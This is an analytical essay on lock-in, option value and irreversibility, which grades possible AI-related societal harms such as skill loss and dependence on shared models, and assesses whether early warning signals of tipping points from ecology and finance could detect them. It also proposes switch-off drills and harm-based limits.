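The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard is a reason not to assume that apparent lock-in causes harm. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout, because they learned the keyboard that offices had and offices bought the keyboard that typists knew. His evidence included US Navy experiments with the rival Dvorak layout, patented in 1936. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes his claim that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing records and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse. They cited ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was only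 2.3% to 6.2% faster.

David's best evidence undermines his conclusion. If employers could recover the cost of retraining in ten days, any employer could have profited by switching without waiting for the rest of the market. Smaller gains would make QWERTY's persistence easier to explain, but would also mean that it does less harm. Suppose a typist loses 20 days of output to retraining and then types 5% faster. She needs 400 working days to make up the loss, so many typists would reasonably not bother. Today, people can change the layout on most computers in a minute through the settings menu, but hardly anyone does.

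The dispute continues. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, list QWERTY's inferiority among the misconceptions that David's article fixed in people's minds. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, restates Liebowitz and Margolis's standard for harmful lock-in, under which people must regret the outcome afterwards and must have had a way to avoid it beforehand. A claim that society is locked into a harmful use of AI should meet the same standard. It has to show that the alternative is better, not only that switching would be hard.

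### The value of keeping a choice open

Since the 1970s, economists have worked out how much extra caution an irreversible step deserves. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land. Someone who leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but someone who builds the dam can't get the valley back. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), since a firm that builds a specialised factory may never be able to resell it.

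Suppose a hospital group could close its training programme for radiologists, the doctors who read scans, and rely on AI. If the AI turns out well, the group gains 100. If it turns out badly, the group loses 60, because it can't restart the programme. The two outcomes are equally likely, and a year of trials would show which one to expect. Waiting for the results would reduce the gain from a good AI to 90.

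| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Close the programme now | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then close it | 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 60 | 15 |
| Wait a year, then close it only if the AI is good | 0.5 × 90 | 45 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support closing the programme now, since 20 is more than zero. But waiting for the trial results is worth 25 more. The gain comes from avoiding the bad outcome, which the group can do only while it still has a choice.

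Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the concept he developed with Arrow relates to Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, which is 45 − 15 = 30. Dixit and Pindyck's measures the value of waiting to learn compared with the best choice available without waiting, which is 45 − 20 = 25. The difference of 5 is the loss from delaying.

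According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Without the trials, waiting is worth only 15, so the group should close the programme at once. If the group could restart the programme after a bad first year for a total loss of 10, closing now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or 45, the same as waiting with the trials. A larger loss would make waiting the better choice, so caution can be worthwhile even when a harm is reversible, if reversing it is costly enough.

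*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle along these lines, in which society pays a premium to keep its options open while it gathers information. In the example, it should pay at most 25. This limit is useful because the argument doesn't justify caution at any price.

Irreversibility also counts against regulation that is hard to undo. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, for instance when people have bought equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. A permanent ban on AI in radiology might drive specialist companies out of business and scatter their engineers. If the AI would have saved lives, repealing the ban years later would not bring back the companies or the patients who died without it. If the group's numbers had described the ban, with 100 for stopping a bad AI and −60 for stopping a good one, the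 better choice would have been to learn more before imposing it.

Both arguments favor reversible steps. The hospital group could test the AI at two hospitals while it keeps training radiologists, and a government could pass a rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it. But companies may wait for a temporary rule to lapse, and if AI spreads during the trial, reversing course may become impractical anyway. The case for a stricter rule is strongest where adopting the AI would be harder to reverse than the rule. A parliament can repeal a training requirement in a few months, but a specialty that has lost its teachers may need 15 years to produce new ones.

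### When a reversible harm does as much damage

Reversible harms can deserve alarm too, because reversing them may take longer than the rest of a person's working life. A fish-plant worker who lost her job in 1992 at the age of 40 was 74 when northern cod returned to the healthy zone.

Whether a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one can depend on how much people discount the future. Suppose harm A does 10 units of damage a year for 30 years and then ends, while harm B does 5 units a year forever. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the present value of the total damage is about 196 for harm A and 167 for harm B, so the temporary harm is worse. Without discounting, the totals are equal after 60 years, at 300 each, and after that the permanent harm is worse by an amount that grows without limit. People who care about the very long run therefore have good reason to treat permanence as special,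 as writers on existential risk do, but a government that has to weigh harms over the next few decades has much less reason to.

Reversible harms can also contain irreversible ones. Doctors who lose some of their skill at finding growths in the bowel may well regain it after a few months of practice, but a patient whose cancer they missed in the meantime may not recover. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on a model in which the expected harm from an AI agent is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how widely the damage spreads. The agent's designer can reduce harm by reviewing its actions, making them reversible, or removing its ability to do damage. The model's central result is that review and reversal can't replace prevention for the irreversible part of the harm. So a plan to restore human skills later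 should not count as protection for patients over the next few years.

### Grading the AI harms

Of the harms graded below, only shared outages have a record of recoveries from failures of the relevant kind. The grades for lost knowledge, locked-in beliefs and AI-enforced rule come from models or arguments, and better data could change any of them.

| Harm | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of genuine recordings | Deadlock, possibly hysteresis | Signed recordings would help, but only if camera makers, platforms and publishers all preserve the signatures. Hysteresis would require honest recording to fall steeply as trust falls, which nobody has measured. |
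| One person's lost skill | Probably too expensive at worst | People can practise again, at the cost of time and slower work. Few studies have checked how much skill returns. |
| A profession's lost skill | Deadlock, later too expensive | An employer that trains beginners may lose them to rivals that don't, and the cost rises as teachers retire. Know-how that nobody wrote down becomes irreversible when the last practitioners die. |
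| Knowledge collapse | Hysteresis | In the model, a limit on AI accuracy that would have prevented the decline is too weak to reverse it. |
| Outage of a shared model | None of the four | Past outages of shared software ended within days. One could still cause lasting damage by triggering something else, such as a bank run. |
| Dependence on a shared supplier | Too expensive | Rivals exist, but for most customers replacing the system costs more than occasional outages do. |
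| False beliefs that circulate through AI | Deadlock | Recovery needs many users to lower their trust in the AI at about the same time. |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Deadlock, later irreversible for citizens | Countries that hold back may fall behind the others. Once AI can police and fight, citizens may have no leverage left. |
| A regime that AI enforces | Irreversible, if the technology works as its theorists expect | Such a regime would need no successors and no human soldiers. Nobody has built one, and foreign rivals might still bring it down. |

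## Whether a tipping point could be detected beforehand

Rebuilding a lost skill gets harder each year, so a warning before the threshold would be valuable. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such warnings for about two decades. Their main candidate is the early warning signal, a statistical change in data that can precede a tipping point, such as slower recovery from shocks.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

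In the newspaper equation, dx/dt = c + x − x³, a small disturbance to the good state shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, where x is the newspaper's health in that state. As support, c, falls towards the fold at −0.385, this rate falls to zero, which mathematicians call critical slowing down.

Slower recovery changes ordinary data in two ways. If the recovery rate is r, the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e^(−r), which rises as r falls because more of each disturbance survives until the next reading. The variance of the readings is proportional to 1/r, so it also rises, because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded.

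| Support c | Recovery rate | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Correlation between readings | Variance (1 at c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

A researcher could estimate the threshold from these traces without knowing the equation. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls almost linearly as support declines. A line through the squared rates at c = 0 and c = −0.3 reaches zero at about −0.37, close to the true threshold.

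Ashwin and colleagues tested forecasts that extend a trend over time. These forecasts work only if the change is slow compared with the system's recovery, the noise is weak, the recovery rate can be estimated reliably, and the trend continues. A good fit to past data does not guarantee that the trend will continue. If support stopped falling at −0.3, the newspaper would probably survive for a long time, despite the forecast of collapse.

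### Lakes, hives and markets

The best field evidence comes from a deliberate attempt to push a lake past a tipping point. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a lake that was full of small, plankton-eating fish and held 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The researchers added 42 more bass in 2008 and 2009, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Over three summers, they measured chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains, every five minutes.

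In 2009 and early 2010, chlorophyll in the altered lake at times varied far more than in its neighbour, and its recovery rate came close to zero. By August 2010 the two lakes were similar in fish, plankton and chlorophyll, so the signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but after it had begun. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass would have stopped the change.

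Carpenter and colleagues designed the experiment to give the method the best chance of working, with slow change, frequent measurement and a reference lake. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

Ordinary monitoring data gave much poorer results. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long records of algae and tiny animals from nine lakes. Only four of the 18 records changed in the way expected of a fold. Even with the data processing that worked best for each method, most indicators did no better than chance. The most successful method, which combined data on many kinds of plankton, classified 71% of yearly records correctly, with an uncertainty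 range of 47% to 87%.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a machine-learning model. It correctly classified 92% of the monthly series that tipped, but only 20% of those that didn't. A version trained on rescaled data had the opposite problem, correctly classifying only 12% of the series that tipped and 77% of those that didn't.

These results are discouraging because, according to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, shallow lakes are the ecosystems where theory most strongly predicts the method should work. The review also describes another signal, called flickering, in which a system jumps back and forth between two states before settling in the new one. Sediment from one lake showed flickering years before the water turned permanently murky.

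Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues looked for early warnings of collapse in temperature records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, November 2026). Five of the hives collapsed after a mite infestation. Variance and correlation often rose before the collapses, but they also rose in hives that survived.

The researchers scored each indicator by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so guessing would score 50%. With daily temperatures, variance scored 32% and correlation 48%. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 53% and correlation 38%. Falling average temperature did slightly better, at 57% and 66%, but there were only 25 possible pairs of hives, so even 66% means about 16 or 17 correct rankings. In simulated colonies, the signals became statistically reliable only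 after about 1,600 days of data, whereas mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

Financial markets provide far more data, but the results are no clearer. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* finds that variability in American, German and British stock indices rose before crashes, but recovery did not slow. *Statistical early-warning indicators based on Auto-Regressive Moving-Average processes* (2014) reports a signal in the hourly euro-dollar exchange rate, but adds that the signal "seems to appear too early" compared with physical systems.

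Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2018), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, looked for the signals in about 477 million Twitter messages from 2009. Variance and correlation in the use of three hashtags rose before Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas. But the holidays caused the surges in hashtag use, which anyone could have predicted. Kuehn and colleagues chose known events to test whether such signals appear in social media at all, and they do not claim the method would work for unexpected events.

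### Why signals fail or mislead

A system's recovery need not slow before chance or a sudden shock tips it. With support steady at −0.3, the scandal described earlier tips the newspaper, even though its recovery rate the day before is the same as it has been for years. Boettiger and colleagues cite a study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, which found no slowing in ice-core records and attributed the changes to random fluctuation, but another team disagreed. Monitoring could still show that the newspaper recovers less than half as fast as it did at c = 0, and is therefore more vulnerable to a scandal, but it could not show when a scandal will happen.

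Rapid change leaves too little time to collect data. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, say that a reliable estimate of the spread ideally needs 50 or more readings under the same conditions. With 50 readings from the newspaper, one unit of time apart, the estimated correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.27, almost as large as the difference between the correlations at c = 0 and c = −0.3. Near the threshold, successive readings are so alike that 50 give about as much information on the variance as nine independent ones. If support fell from 0 to −0.4 over those 50 units, a researcher would have a single estimate that mixed healthy and failing conditions.

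One alternative is to measure many units once, such as 100 hospitals on the same day. MacLaren and colleagues simulated this approach on 35 networks and found that the best indicator depended on how the system tipped. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks* (Masuda, 2026) explains part of the reason. Hospitals have lasting differences in size and patients, so the variance across them combines these differences with the fluctuations that provide the warning. The lasting differences can shrink as the fluctuations grow, which may hide the signal. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier baseline makes the variance more reliable but does little to improve several other indicators.

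In **coupled systems**, the danger can build in a system that nobody is monitoring. For example, the newspaper's support might come from a local advertising market that weakens for 20 years but stays in its own good state. The newspaper's support hardly changes. Then the market tips, and support falls past −0.385 within two years. Readings from the newspaper could give at most two years of warning of a problem that took 20 years to develop. Ashwin and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where a slow system drives a faster one. They could sometimes predict tipping in the slow system but not in the fast one.

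Even a real warning signal can appear in only one part of a system, or without any tipping. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of young fish, adults and predators in which only the young fish showed slowing before a collapse. In other models, variance and correlation rise before a smooth, harmless change, or variance falls before an extinction.

Choosing a warning indicator after the event makes the method look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) compares this with a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that a man must be guilty because he matched a description that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match. But several innocent people in a large population could match it. Researchers risk a similar error if they test a signal only on systems that collapsed, because a system that tips by chance must first drift towards the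 boundary, and that drift can look like a warning.

Researchers must also choose how to remove trends, how many readings to include and which statistic to use. If 20 independent combinations each have a 5% chance of producing a false signal, the chance that at least one does is 64%. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions* (Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong, 2018) searched two exchange rates for the settings that best revealed transitions. Those settings would need a test on new data before anyone relied on them. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (2018), a study of cryptocurrencies, kept the indicator that had shown a signal, dropped one that hadn't, and set a separate alarm level for each currency.

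A fairer test is whether a signal persists under most reasonable settings. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) applies this test to seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets and reports that the signals differed between events.

### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 5% of monitored cases eventually tip, and a warning signal detects 80% of them but also goes off in 20% of the cases that never tip. Of 1,000 cases, 50 tip and the signal detects 40. It also goes off in 190 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 230 alarms, about 17%, are correct.

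The answer depends heavily on how common tipping is:

| Share of cases that tip | Chance of tipping after an alarm | Chance of tipping without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Half the hives in the bee study collapsed, so an alarm from this signal would have been right 80% of the time there. In a region where one hive in 20 collapsed, it would be right 17% of the time. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If someone checked a stable system every month and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%.

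An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. If a precaution costs 1 and always prevents a loss of 10, acting on all 230 alarms costs 230 and prevents losses of 400, because 40 of the alarms are correct. If the loss is only 5, the precautions still cost 230 but prevent losses of only 200. Proverbio and colleagues similarly suggest that beekeepers could benefit from an imperfect alert that came a month early.

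A second signal would help if its errors were independent of the first signal's errors. If both signals then raised an alarm, the chance of tipping would be 46%. But variance and correlation calculated from the same record tend to be wrong at the same time.

### Applying the method to AI harms

Theory doesn't predict slowing before every AI harm. A faulty update to a widely shared model arrives as a shock, so there is nothing to detect beforehand. Models of knowledge collapse and the trust loop can have folds, so slowing could in principle appear in them. It should also appear in the lock-in model, where beliefs circulate between people and an AI. If each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by 0.64, half of it fades in about 1.6 round trips. At 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, this takes 17 round trips.

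Few records are long enough to show such a change. Gallup's yearly question on trust in the media has produced at most about 30 readings since 1997. A monthly survey would need just over four years, about as long as ChatGPT has existed, to collect 50 readings. Those 50 readings would give only one estimate, and a trend requires several.

Scandals and outages disturb trust and work, but they differ in size and kind, so a slower recovery may only mean a worse event. The technology also changes while the data accumulate. A new model can alter how people use AI within weeks, which breaks the assumption of slow change, and it may alter the feedback itself. Finally, nobody knows how often societies tip because of AI, so researchers could not convert an alarm into a probability as in the example above.

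### Measuring dependence directly

Organisations can measure how well people cope without AI, and how quickly they recover, without relying on any theory of warning signals.

| What to measure | How | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Test people on days without AI | Airlines test pilots in simulators. In medicine, the evidence comes from occasional studies such as the Polish one. |
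| Ability to work without AI | Switch it off on a planned day and record the work completed | No regular public results seem to exist. |
| Dependence on one model | Count the users or decisions that rely on each underlying model | British financial regulators survey firms about their suppliers. |
| False denials | Find the share of recordings called fake that prove genuine | Researchers and the Brennan Center collect cases, but nobody seems to publish a regular rate. |
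| Return to manual work | Estimate the time and cost, then test the estimate on a small team | Few firms, judging by the British survey's answers on cloud suppliers. |

**Skill tests** need many cases. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in the share of colonoscopies that find a growth requires about 810 examinations done without AI before the change and 810 after it. A clinic that worked without AI one day a month, and did 30 examinations that day, would need 27 months for each set. Twenty such clinics pooling their results would need less than two months.

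**Switch-off drills** could start with an hour in a low-risk department and build up to a day or a week. The AI can keep running out of sight so someone can check afterwards for anything the staff missed. The organisation should record errors as well as output, and repeat the drill under similar conditions. If output takes three days to return to normal in one year's drill and nine days in the next, the organisation has measured slower recovery directly.

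Concentration should be measured by underlying model, since products with different names may run on the same one. If three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of users, the squares of the shares add up to 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6, so the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal suppliers. If the two largest also depend on the same cloud company, they count as one supplier for outages, and the figure drops to about 1.5. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which could provide some of this data.

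**False denials** are harder to count because many disputes are never settled. If people called 100 recordings fake in a year, and investigators found 40 genuine, 25 fake and 35 impossible to judge, between 40% and 75% of the denials would be false. That rate is of little use without the number of disputes, since ten false denials among 12 disputes do less harm than 400 among 1,000.

### Setting a limit without knowing the threshold

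A limit on how far health may fall can work even if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the newspaper's backers agree to restore support to 0 whenever health drops below 0.7. If support suddenly falls from 0 to −0.4, health reaches 0.7 after about 2.4 units of time. The backers then have more than 14 units before health reaches 0, after which restoring support to 0 would no longer save the newspaper. The rescue would be unnecessary only if support settled between about −0.36 and −0.385, where the good state still exists but lies below 0.7.

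The backers only need to know a level of health from which the newspaper can still recover. An organisation can find such a level by increasing its use of AI in small steps and holding a drill after each one. It moves to the next step only if staff can still do the essential work and recover in an acceptable time. The steps have to be slow, because a drill held a month after a change mostly tests skills that people learned before the change.

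The insurer that needed 60 assessors to cope without AI could have agreed to start hiring again when fewer than 70 remained. It would then have started hiring at its fourth yearly check, when it had 66, a year before it lost the ability to cope without AI. This margin also allows for mistakes in the estimate of 60.

British financial regulators already use limits based on harm. Since March 2025, banks and other large financial firms have had to show that they can keep important services within an "impact tolerance", the most a service can be disrupted before the disruption causes intolerable harm. Regulators could require firms to show in drills that they can meet the same tolerance with their AI switched off. Firms might schedule these drills for quiet days or rehearse for them, so regulators would do better to choose the dates at random.

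Trust in recordings does not end at a single moment, but researchers could track it by showing a panel of people a new mix of genuine and fake videos every few months. The 37% error rate for real videos in the November 2025 experiment could serve as a baseline. A public body could commit in advance to paying for better verification if the share of genuine videos that people reject passed an agreed level.

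A switch-off drill would be of little use against a government that had handed its police and army to AI, because the people who would have to order the switch-off benefit from the system. Limits would have to exist before that point, such as a law that reserves certain decisions and posts for people.
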